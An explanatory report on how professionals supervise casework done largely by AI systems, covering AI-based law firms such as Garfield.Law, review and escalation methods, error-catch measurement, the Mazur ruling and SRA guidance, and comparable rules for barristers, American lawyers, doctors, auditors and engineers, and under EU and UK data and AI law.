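# Professional supervision of casework done mostly by machines

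## What does it mean to supervise a case that a machine has handled?

Professional supervision means overseeing work that other people do and being answerable for it as the qualified person. A solicitor supervises the paralegal who drafts a claim form, a consultant supervises the junior doctor who examines a patient, and an audit partner supervises the assistants who test a company's invoices. At insurers and government offices, senior staff similarly answer for the files that caseworkers prepare. AI systems now do much of the supervised work. They gather the facts, draft the documents and often propose the decision, but the professional who signs is still answerable for the result.

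States license professions largely because clients cannot judge the work for themselves. A house buyer cannot tell a sound report on the title from a careless one until, perhaps years later, a neighbour turns out to have a right of way across the garden. The client relies instead on the licence, whose holder has passed examinations, follows rules of conduct, usually carries insurance and can lose the right to practise. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) licenses solicitors and law firms in England and Wales. Its then chief executive, Paul Philip, said in 2025 that trust in legal services "depends on the public knowing that high professional standards are being met".

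Licensed professionals have never had to do all the work themselves. In *Garfield Law*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview from August 2025, Philip Young, a former commercial litigator in the City of London, described how a court document is usually drafted. A junior writes the first draft, a more senior lawyer amends it, the junior may amend it again, and a partner may change it once more. The version that reaches the court is often quite different from the first draft. The partner is the supervising professional, the person answerable for casework done by others, and English conduct rules hold a supervising solicitor accountable for that work.

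### The steps of casework

Casework takes one person's matter from intake to decision. It includes gathering facts, applying the rules to them, drafting, deciding, and communicating with the client and others involved. Machines have advanced further on some of these steps than on others. Conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house from seller to buyer, is an example.

By late 2026, England had a cluster of conveyancing firms designed around AI from the start. Legal Futures' *AI-native conveyancing* (2026), a guest post by Bruce Griffin, names two of them, Keith and Farringdon. Griffin runs an older-style firm, Eden, which uses AI for little more than gathering facts from memoranda of sale and mortgage offers, and leaves the interpretation to its property lawyers. Koala Legal, a start-up in Sheffield, gives its AI more of the work. As Rose reported in *AI-driven conveyancing start-up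 set to expand nationally* (2026), its system files an incoming memorandum of sale and starts ordering searches before anyone opens the email. It also suggests replies to enquiries and reports on title. A conveyancer looks at anything addressed to the other side before it is sent, but the system answers clients' WhatsApp requests for updates itself.

These firms say they leave decisions to people. Alecto, another of them, promises that its technology "reads, checks and chases every part of your move" while the client's own conveyancer "makes every decision that matters". The slogan doesn't specify which decisions those are. It is also early to judge the model by its results. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, reported that Alecto claimed £6m in annualised revenue but submitted 23 applications relating to registered land in October, according to Land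 Registry figures, compared with 10,396 from ONP Solicitors.

Reserving only the decision for a human can let earlier errors through. A conveyancer who works from a machine's summary of the file decides on the facts in that summary. If the system missed a restrictive covenant at the first step, even a careful conveyancer will not catch it when making the decision at the fourth, unless they also open the original documents.

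### A small debt claim at Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, which Young founded with the quantum physicist Daniel Long, is the best-documented case of a law firm that works this way. The SRA authorised it in 2025 as the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. It recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In its software, a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text by predicting likely words, extracts information and drafts documents. A conventional program with fixed rules controls which steps are available and checks limits such as the £10,000 ceiling and the deadline for bringing a claim.

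Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield handles a claim. The client, say a plumber with an unpaid bill, uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and searches Companies House, the public register, for signs that a corporate debtor is insolvent. The plumber then chooses between a "polite chaser" for £2 and a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a lawsuit, for £7.50. Garfield drafts the letter, and the plumber checks its facts and approves it. If the debtor replies, Garfield assesses the reply and drafts a response.

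Young estimates that letters before action resolve 70 to 80% of claims. For the rest, Garfield sends a claim form to the court electronically. A debtor who doesn't respond faces an application for default judgment, and one who admits the debt usually asks for time to pay. If the debtor defends the claim, it goes to compulsory telephone mediation and, if that doesn't settle it, to a short hearing. Garfield prepares the bundle of evidence and a skeleton argument (a written outline of the case) for the hearing.

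Under its authorisation, the system takes no step without the client's approval, and it cannot propose case law because language models are prone to inventing precedents. The client's approval is a real check on the facts, since a plumber knows whether the boiler was installed on the 3rd or the 13th, but it is a poor check on the law, because clients who need the firm usually cannot tell whether the particulars of claim leave out something the judge would need. Checking the law falls to a named solicitor, whom the SRA holds responsible for all the system's outputs.

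One contested claim has reached judgment. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed nearly £7,000 and first logged on to Garfield in July 2025. According to *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), a report in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊, she answered step-by-step questions about which invoices were unpaid, what the parties had agreed, and which terms were oral and which she could prove by email. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, reports that Garfield then produced the letter before claim, the claim itself, the response to a defence and counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and helped with the court's directions questionnaire. A barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026 and won. Taquidir had paid Garfield about £400, plus court fees.

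Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, but Young's own accounts of the firm's practice contradict this. At the launch in May 2025, Young said in Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, "I'm checking everything before it goes out", and planned to move over time to "a risk-based sampling approach". That autumn a solicitor still checked each document before it was sent, but Young's plan for growth had changed. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reported that Young would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for one person to check, and would also add automated checks. In April 2026 Young told Thomas, for *Future of law* (2026), that a lawyer checks documents made with language models before the firm issues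 them. The latest account, Wooff's *A Spotter’s Guide to the AI Law Firm* (July 2026), describes Young as reviewing AI-generated content and handling exceptions. There is no public sign that the firm has moved to sampling.

Low volume may explain the full check at Garfield. Clients had started a little over 600 claims in just over a year, or roughly ten a week, and most needed only letters. One experienced solicitor can read that much. The full check is therefore weak evidence about what happens at a firm with a hundred times the caseload.

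### Forms of review, and escalation

Garfield uses review before release, in which a professional checks the machine's output before it takes effect. If the professional finds a mistake, the only loss is the time it takes to fix, but every case has to wait for a person.

With review after release, the professional checks the output after it has taken effect, so they can correct errors but not prevent them. How much that matters depends on what the document does. A follow-up email can correct a wrong date in a progress update. Suing the wrong company is harder to undo, because by the time of the review the client has paid a court fee and the company may have hired a lawyer.

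Sample review means checking only some cases, chosen at random or by risk, before or after release. Recidiviz, which builds software for corrections agencies, describes a mix of full and sample review in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*. An automated evaluator grades the AI's outputs as good, partial or bad. Human reviewers read every output graded partial or bad, and a sample of those graded good to find what the evaluator has missed. A firm can also start by checking every case, then check fewer as results come in, as Young planned to do and as a Utah pilot of prescription renewals by AI does.

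In escalation, the machine passes an individual case to a professional because a rule requires it, because something about the case is doubtful, or because a person asks. LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, relies heavily on escalation. The firm advises on UK immigration routes for a fixed £149. It draws its legal conclusions from encoded rules and uses generative AI only in the interface. Sebastian Jenks, its head of commercial, told Thomas that a large proportion of immigration cases depend on objective criteria. When a case depends on someone's credibility, or on whether removal would be a proportionate interference with family life, the system organises the evidence and flags the case for human input.

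LawFairy's first completed consumer case went to a lawyer because the client wanted one. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the case of a Swiss national whose adviser had prepared an application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right route. A consultant solicitor then found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application to approval.

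Escalation misses the cases that nobody flags. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group, warns that a rule-based system may fail to detect that an exception missing from its rules applies to the facts. It will then return an answer without flagging a problem. Conveyancers have met the same difficulty. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* describes a firm that has designed a tool to highlight problems in the information packs sellers provide. Among other things, the firm wants to test whether and how to assure users that common problems the tool has not highlighted are really absent.

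### Measuring whether review works

A firm can describe exactly how it reviews cases and still not know whether the review finds anything. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) points out that neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, yet offers a practical way to assess how effectively a lawyer oversees AI-assisted work. Three rates are commonly used, and they measure different things.

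The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the supervising professional notices and corrects. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the professional changes or rejects. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the professional and the machine reach the same answer, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Three supervisors each review all the outputs. One reads them carefully, one signs them all, and one changes 40 picked at random. Assume that changing a wrong output corrects it and changing a right one makes it wrong.

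| Supervisor | Outputs changed | Errors corrected | Catch rate | Override rate | Agreement rate | Cases wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads with care | 40 | 30 | 60% | 4% | 96% | 30 |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Changes 40 at random | 40 | 2 | 4% | 4% | 96% | 86 |

The careful supervisor corrects 30 errors, spoils 10 good outputs and leaves 20 errors standing, so 30 cases end up wrong where the machine alone would have left 50. The random one has exactly the same override and agreement rates and makes matters a good deal worse. Only the catch rate tells them apart. (Agreement here is just what remains after overrides. It becomes a separate measure when the professional decides the case without first seeing the machine's answer.)

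Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers the catch rate. Suppose the careful supervisor begins to skim after months of mostly sound drafts, and now corrects only 10 of the 50 errors while still spoiling 10 good outputs. The override rate falls from 4% to 2%, and agreement rises to 98%. A manager who watches only those two rates will conclude that the machine has improved.

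Young said in April 2026 that lawyers at Garfield rarely need to adjust what the system produces, and that before long "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". Such a low override rate could mean that the drafts are excellent, or that the person checking them has stopped finding the faults. To tell which, someone has to count the errors independently, for instance by redoing a batch of cases from scratch.

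### How a machine differs from a junior

Like a trainee, a machine produces drafts that need checking and does better on routine matters. But supervising a trainee relies on several things that a machine does not supply.

Supervision adds proportionally more time to a case when a machine prepares the draft. In 2025 the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* had Garfield and a trainee solicitor, Charlotte Jaques, each prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. Jaques took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 including VAT. Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. Twenty minutes of supervision would add a twelfth to the time spent on a four-hour draft, but would triple the time spent on a ten-minute one. Low fees also limit how much supervision a firm can fund. At the £225 an hour before VAT charged for Jaques, the £7.50 price of a letter before action would cover two minutes of work. A supervisor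 may also have many drafts to check, since Garfield's listing on the accounting platform Xero advertises creating many claims at once to clear a backlog of debtors.

Jaques's supervisor, Zainab Zaeem, compared the two sets of documents without knowing who had prepared which, and preferred the trainee's because they included more information. This was a single comparison, and Zaeem was from the trainee's firm. But she could compare Garfield's documents with a second version, whereas a solicitor who sees only the machine's draft has to notice what is missing without that help.

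A supervisor can tell little about whether a machine's draft is correct from how well it is written. A struggling junior tends to leave gaps, hedges and questions in the margin, which an experienced partner recognises, but a language model writes its wrong paragraphs as smoothly as its right ones. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the reviewer may see a tidy paragraph and an "Approve" button but not the sources the system ignored. David Howorth of the document-software company Avvoka, quoted in the Law Gazette, calls invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error, because a cited rule either exists or does not, but lawyers miss even those. In 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court with the results of an AI search, although the tool had repeatedly displayed reminders to check citations against authoritative sources.

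A trainee who misunderstands how interest accrues on a late payment will get it wrong only in their own files, but the same fault in software recurs in every claim of that type. If it affected one claim in twenty, about 30 clients across Garfield's first 600 claims would have the same mistake in their papers. However, one repair then fixes every later case. Software can also be tested in ways no trainee would tolerate. Long says Garfield's team spends most of its time on tests, some of which use a language model to play a client who has a small debt to collect, or who turns out not to have one.

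Finally, juniors have a reason to speak up when a case is beyond their ability, because trainees want to qualify and newly qualified solicitors want to keep their licences. No regulator can strike off software, so the professional sanction falls entirely on whoever signs. A junior will also have thought the case through, however imperfectly, and can answer questions about it. When a machine prepares the file and a solicitor spends two minutes on it, there may be nobody who has thought it through. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) raises the worry that lawyers will remain personally responsible for judgements they no longer reason through themselves.

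## What do existing rules require of the professional in charge?

Most professions make a qualified person answerable for the work they delegate, but the specific duties vary widely. An English solicitor in charge of routine debt claims may be able to rely on regular meetings and a sample of files. An American engineer who first sees a design when it is finished is not allowed to seal it. Under data-protection law, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, and that person needs no professional licence. Most of these rules predate software that can prepare a whole case, and regulators have mostly extended them to cover AI.

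The fullest recent discussion comes from England, where a dispute over legal fees led the courts to consider what a supervising solicitor must do.

### Mazur and unqualified staff

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six legal activities to authorised people, such as solicitors, and a few exempt people. One is the conduct of litigation, which means issuing court proceedings, prosecuting or defending them, and taking formal steps such as serving a statement of case. Anyone who carries on a reserved activity without entitlement commits a crime, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were doing so.

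The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used a second firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, to pursue two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for fees. Solicitors Journal's *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* reports that Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, issued the proceedings although he held no practising certificate. Mazur and Stuart challenged a costs bill on that ground. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* recounts that Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court on 16 September 2025 that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation, even under a solicitor's supervision, and could only support an authorised person.

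Many firms had worked the other way for years. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of solicitors, barristers and other lawyers, describes the effects in *Regulators strengthen conduct of litigation guidance*: some firms reassigned work, and some people lost their jobs, retired early or faced demotion. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), whose members often run cases without their own litigation rights, appealed.

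The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026, in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). Sir Colin Birss, who gave the leading judgment, divided the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" in two. The "conduct of litigation" is the set of tasks, and the words "carry on" "refer to direction and control of, and responsibility for ..." (quoted in Pump Court Chambers' *Judgment Day*, 2026). A paralegal who issues a claim for a solicitor is therefore doing the tasks, while the solicitor carries on the litigation. Birss also relied on the fact that solicitors had delegated litigation to unqualified clerks since at least the 1880s, and he saw nothing to suggest that Parliament meant to end this practice in 2007.

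The SRA and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued that an authorised person must approve each step before staff take it. The judges rejected this as a universal rule. A complex or risky case may need prior approval of individual steps, but general instructions, regular oversight and periodic sampling may be enough for routine work such as standard debt recovery. So English law does not always require review before release, or a check of every case, even for work that Parliament has reserved to qualified people.

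The qualified person must stay in charge. In Birss's words, delegation "requires proper direction, management supervision and control". Bevan Brittan (2026), a law firm, notes that the responsibility a solicitor must keep extends to the professional principles in the Act, including independence, proper standards of work and duties to the court. Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but cautioned that the unauthorised person must be "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If they are not, they commit an offence, even if the file names an authorised supervisor.

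It is less clear when bad supervision counts as no supervision. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) takes the strict view that without appropriate supervision, both the employee and the supervisor are committing crimes. Birss gave that reading some support by making the delegation lawful "provided" that the solicitor puts appropriate arrangements in place. But Andrews's test depends on who the employee is acting on behalf of. A solicitor who decides the strategy, gives the instructions and then checks too few files may have broken professional rules but still be the person conducting the case. Under the strict reading, any misjudgment about how many files to check could lead to prosecution, which seems a lot to infer from a judgment that left the details of supervision to regulators.

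### What the SRA expects of a supervisor

After losing the argument in Mazur, the SRA rewrote its supervision guidance in June 2026, expanding it from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The SRA's *Effective supervision* explains duties already in the SRA's rules and adds no new standards. Solicitors remain accountable for work carried out through the people they supervise, and must supervise it effectively. Every firm also needs at least one supervisor with three or more years in legal practice.

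The SRA prescribes no single model and expects firms to work from the risks. The main ones are:

- how badly a mistake could hurt the client, and whether anyone could put it right afterwards (imprisonment and deportation are the examples of serious harm)
- how much judgement the work needs
- whether the client is vulnerable
- how experienced, competent and busy the person doing the work is
- how much time the supervisor has, especially if they also carry their own cases.

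These factors also determine the span of supervision, meaning how many people or cases one supervisor can look after. The SRA gives no number, but it warns that when the span is too wide, supervision becomes infrequent, reactive or too dependent on formal processes. In one of the guidance's fictional case studies, a solicitor with a full caseload supervises ten paralegals and looks at their work every few months, which the SRA would not consider effective supervision.

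A supervisor of high-risk work might need "some awareness of every file". For broadly low-risk, standardised work, checking a small sample may be enough, but the sample must include work that the supervisee has not asked the supervisor to look at. That gives the supervisor some chance of finding problems that nobody escalated.

Another fictional firm handles a large volume of high-risk work, including legal aid cases, and checks only a small sample because nobody could realistically review every file. The SRA says a firm with this business model must pay for the supervision it needs. A high volume of work doesn't justify lighter checks when a mistake could do serious harm. This matters for machine casework because a firm that buys software to handle ten times as many cases won't be able to review every file either.

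The timing of review also depends on the work. In advisory or transactional matters, the supervisor may need to see only the final product. In more complex matters, the supervisor needs to follow the case as it develops. Each review should check whether the legal work is accurate and meets the client's needs, whether staff followed the firm's policies, whether any ethical issue arises, and whether the file shows what has been done.

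#### Direction through a standing process

A supervisor must be able to show that they directed the progress of each matter, but they need not give instructions case by case. The SRA also accepts a clear work process that sets out the standard approach and sends anything non-standard to the supervisor.

Its main example is an imaginary firm that handles low-value injury claims from road accidents. One solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor writes the template documents and the rules about who may do what, meets the legal executives weekly, and studies figures on caseloads, case duration, settlements, complaints and audit scores. The paralegals may draft letters to medical experts and summarise the reports that come back, but only the solicitor decides whether a report is adequate and whether it helps or damages the claim.

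A process can also spread one mistake across many clients. In a fictional conveyancing case, six paralegals advise buyers of leasehold homes from a detailed template. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise they should read the leases too. Their supervising partner samples none of their work and doesn't investigate the first complaints, so the mistake lasts for more than five years. Checking even a few finished files against the leases would have exposed it. Badly maintained software can fail in much the same way.

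#### Evidence of supervision

Firms must be able to produce evidence of their supervision arrangements and their reasons for choosing them. Emails, file notes and time records are enough to show that supervision took place, and firms need not record every informal conversation about a draft. The arrangements must also work, since the SRA says that "merely putting supervision arrangements in place is necessary but not sufficient". However, the guidance does not require a firm to find out what share of errors its supervision catches.

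Several regulators told the Legal Services Board that few of their members were breaking the litigation rules. In July 2026 the board found that the regulators' limited knowledge of how supervision worked in practice may have made those assessments less reliable. It asked them for better data and for clear guidance on adequate supervision in both routine and higher-risk cases.

### Can a solicitor delegate to software?

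Mazur concerned human staff. The SRA's new guidance covers AI in two short paragraphs. They require "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. They do not specify whether reviewing a sample of the work is enough, or whether a standing process counts as direction when software follows it.

The SRA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a warning notice. The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and that the issues under investigation included inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. *Misuse of AI* (2026) reminds solicitors that AI has no legal personality, so they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. The SRA also expects them to be assured that every case they cite to a court is genuine,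 relevant and verifiable. That leaves little room for checking only a sample of citations, even at a firm that samples the rest of its work. Supervisors may also be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

A harder question than accountability is whether a solicitor whose software runs a case is still conducting the litigation. Before the appeal, Philip Young of Garfield.Law argued in an article reported by Legal Futures that software is not a "person" under the 2007 Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He is probably right that a program cannot commit the offence, but that doesn't show that the solicitor named on the file is conducting the case.

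Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* covers guidance that the Law Society issued while the High Court ruling still stood. The society described the use of AI to make key litigation decisions as legally "unresolved", since the drafters of the Act had plainly not considered it. Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the society's Technology and Law Committee, argued in the Law Gazette that the appeal did not settle the matter. If a system chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing, and a solicitor gives each step only a nominal review, Datoo doubts that the solicitor is conducting the litigation. He compares the solicitor to a fuse, a component designed to fail when the system is under strain.

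If carrying on litigation consists of direction, control and responsibility, as Birss reasons, it shouldn't matter much whether a paralegal or a program fills in the claim form. A solicitor who designs the process, limits what the software may do and can stop it has a good case that they are in charge. The same reasoning counts against a solicitor who has handed those choices to the software. A court could then find that no authorised person was carrying on the litigation, and would have to decide whether anyone, perhaps the company that ran the system, had committed an offence. Under Andrews's test, there is an obvious defendant when the delegate is human, but not when it is software.

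Much routine work, including advice, pre-action letters and correspondence with the other side, falls outside the reserved activity of conducting litigation. A debt firm can therefore automate most of its cases without carrying on that activity. The professional duties to be competent and to supervise still apply to all of this work.

Some of the SRA's methods of supervision suit software well, namely written limits, template documents and sampling of unflagged work. Others depend on the supervisee being a person. The SRA says that supervision should always include some direct discussion between supervisor and supervisee, and it is hard to see what would count as discussion with a program. Escalation works only if the delegate can recognise an unusual case. The SRA also allows lighter checks on someone with a long record of doing similar work well, but a supplier can replace the model inside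 a product overnight without changing the product's name. A firm relying on last year's results would then be judging the new model by the old model's record.

These gaps grow as systems do more by themselves. In *Why AI governance matters*, Roth, a policy manager at the SRA, describes agentic AI as able to plan and carry out multi-stage processes "without continuous human oversight". Roth advises clear lines of human accountability and steps at which a person must verify the work. The SRA also plans to add provisions on AI and supervision to its statement of what solicitors must be competent to do, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026).

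The Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) classes a barrister's use of AI as outsourcing, with the barrister fully responsible for the result. Barristers should understand how a tool was made, what it can and cannot do, and how to evaluate its output methodically. Proper records may include audit logs and the prompts they typed. The board rates spelling tools as likely low risk, legal research as medium, and drafting and agentic features as high. It advises "absolute caution" with agentic systems (Taddia, 2026, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*).

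When a solicitor's firm outsources work entirely, for example to a lawyer abroad, the SRA does not treat the firm as supervising that work, though the firm may have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the provider supervises it. The August warning notice leaves solicitors little room to argue that using software is outsourcing of this kind and carries a lighter duty, because they remain accountable for AI-assisted work however they prepared it.

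### American lawyers and reasonable efforts

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with their own changes. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer with direct authority over a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. Partners must make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures to ensure this. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and the official comments now extend it to outside services such as document-management companies.

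A supervisor's liability for a particular lapse is narrower in the United States than in England, where the code makes the solicitor accountable for the work itself. Under the American Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible if they ordered or knowingly ratified the conduct. A partner or direct supervisor is also responsible if they learned of it in time to prevent or reduce the harm and didn't take reasonable action. An American lawyer who signs a bad brief can still be liable outside Rule 5.3, because they have separate duties of competence and candour to the court.

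The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. It advised managers to set clear policies on AI use and supervisors to make sure staff are trained. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts, having already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and checking the summaries. If those summaries were accurate, the lawyer need not necessarily read all the remaining contracts.

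This comes close to permitting sample review, and the lawyer's comparison of the tool's output with the originals is a better basis for that than general confidence in the product. It leaves open how many contracts make a fair test and how long the result remains valid. A tool that summarises ordinary supply agreements accurately may still miss a termination clause that appears in one contract in two hundred.

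In August 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider agentic AI. The bar's *Agenda Item 6.3* then proposed updated 2026 guidance that covers it. A committee has also released proposed changes to the state's conduct rules for public comment.

### Doctors and nurses

In British medicine, the person who delegates often carries less of the responsibility. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds a doctor accountable for the decision to delegate care and for the steps they took to keep the patient safe, but not for what the colleague then does. Nurses have a somewhat heavier duty, because their code requires them to confirm that the outcome of a task they delegate meets the required standard.

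The doctor's rule makes sense when the delegate is another registered professional, who answers to a regulator for their own mistakes. Software can't be held accountable in that way, so if a doctor who relied on a triage system were accountable only for the decision to use it, no registered professional would answer for the individual assessment. Holding the doctor accountable for everything the system did would give them more responsibility than they have for a human colleague, often with less ability to question the reasoning.

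UK health regulators discussed this problem in February 2026 at a workshop for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026) records the views of 17 service users, 16 regulators and a few others. Its findings are not rules, and no one at the workshop represented the professionals who use AI, who were consulted in separate meetings.

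The participants broadly preferred helping professionals apply existing standards to inventing new ethical principles. One group compared AI-written notes to dictation, where someone else types up a recording and the speaker checks and signs it. The comparison works for software that drafts consultation notes, because the doctor can remember what the patient said, but it works poorly for a system that assesses patients before any doctor meets them, because the doctor cannot check the summary from memory.

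Participants also did not want frontline staff to bear sole responsibility for system-wide faults. The report borrows the phrase "moral crumple zones" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for people who take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong. It suggests that regulators state publicly that AI should meet safety and efficacy standards before deployment, so that a nurse or doctor can reasonably expect someone to have tested it. The employer and manufacturer would then answer for the tool, and the clinician for how they use it with a particular patient. The SRA does not divide responsibility this way for solicitors. It holds firms responsible for their systems, but individual solicitors also remain accountable for AI-assisted work.

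### Auditors and engineers

Under the UK auditing standards, the engagement partner, who leads an audit, has overall responsibility for its quality. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. They must review working papers on significant matters and judgements at suitable points during the audit, but need not read every paper. Before signing the report, they must be satisfied that the evidence is sufficient.

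Auditing standards are stricter about evidence of review than the rules of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The audit file must record who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, when, and how far the review went. It must also let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and concluded. This second requirement is harder to meet if the team cannot explain why an AI tool picked out 40 transactions and passed over 40,000. Guidance on AI from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, leaves these responsibilities with the partner and the firm.

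Thorough paperwork doesn't show whether automated tools improve audits. An audit file can record that a partner reviewed the exceptions an AI tool reported, but contain nothing about the ones it missed. In a 2025 review of the six largest audit firms, the FRC found that they were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

American engineering has the strictest requirement. State laws allow a licensed engineer to seal drawings only if the engineer prepared them or was in "responsible charge" of them, which the national model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers interprets this as active engagement from conception to completion. In its view, an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, however carefully, has not been in responsible charge.

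Engineers have a practical reason for this. A finished drawing shows the chosen design, but not the rejected alternatives or the assumed loads. A reviewer can check that a beam is strong enough for the stated load without learning that the load is wrong. A conveyancer who works only from a machine's summary has the same problem.

The NSPE's ethics board has applied the idea of responsible charge to AI in a scenario published as guidance. An engineer uses an AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater works and gives them only a cursory review. The plans have misaligned dimensions and lack required safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of the tool itself.

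Applied to machine casework, this standard would rule out most of the arrangements that the SRA accepts. An immigration lawyer would have to settle the approach, decide which facts mattered and make the important choices as they arose, rather than just approve a completed application. This would probably prevent some mistakes that a final check misses, but it would also use up much of the time that the software was meant to save. The extra time is easier to justify for a bridge than for a £500 debt.

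### Rules for decisions about people

Some laws apply whatever the organisation's profession, because they protect the person affected by a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

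Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted before the GDPR took effect, an organisation cannot avoid the article by paying someone to click "Approve". The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. That person does not need a professional licence, and having one is not enough to meet the test.

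In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a machine's proposal can count as the decision if the professional who receives it nearly always follows it. A very high agreement rate may then become evidence that the professional had no real part in the decision, although it could equally mean that the machine is usually right.

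The UK has since relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act generally permits significant decisions to be made without a human, provided the people affected receive information about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

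The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, had already described such involvement in its guidance on AI. It said that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider the available information and other relevant factors, and have real authority to reject the recommendation. The guidance describes the reviewer's work on a case in much more detail than the SRA's rules do. But under the new Act, an organisation that cannot meet the test can often let the machine decide and offer a human review to anyone who asks, so a person sees only the cases of people who complain.

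The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep the system's logs for at least six months.

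High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, examining asylum claims, and helping judges to apply the law. A solicitor's drafting software is not on the list. Systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk are also exempt, unless they profile people, so a tool that sorts documents for a caseworker may not be covered. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

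Article 14 names automation bias, which few professional rules do, but it requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. A warning on the screen might partly meet that requirement, but Pinsent Masons' experience with repeated reminders to check citations suggests that such warnings can achieve little.

The table sets the main duties side by side.

| Rules | Who must be qualified | When they must act | Must they see every case? | What proof is required |
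|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA, for solicitors | The authorised person in charge; each firm also needs a supervisor with three years' practice | Before work starts, through instructions or a set process, then at key stages | Not for low-risk standard work; high-risk work may need some awareness of every file | Reasons for the arrangements, and records that supervision took place |
| Bar Standards Board, for barristers | The barrister | Before adopting a tool and each time they use it | Yes: any work done with AI must be accurate | Proper records, which may include audit logs and prompts |
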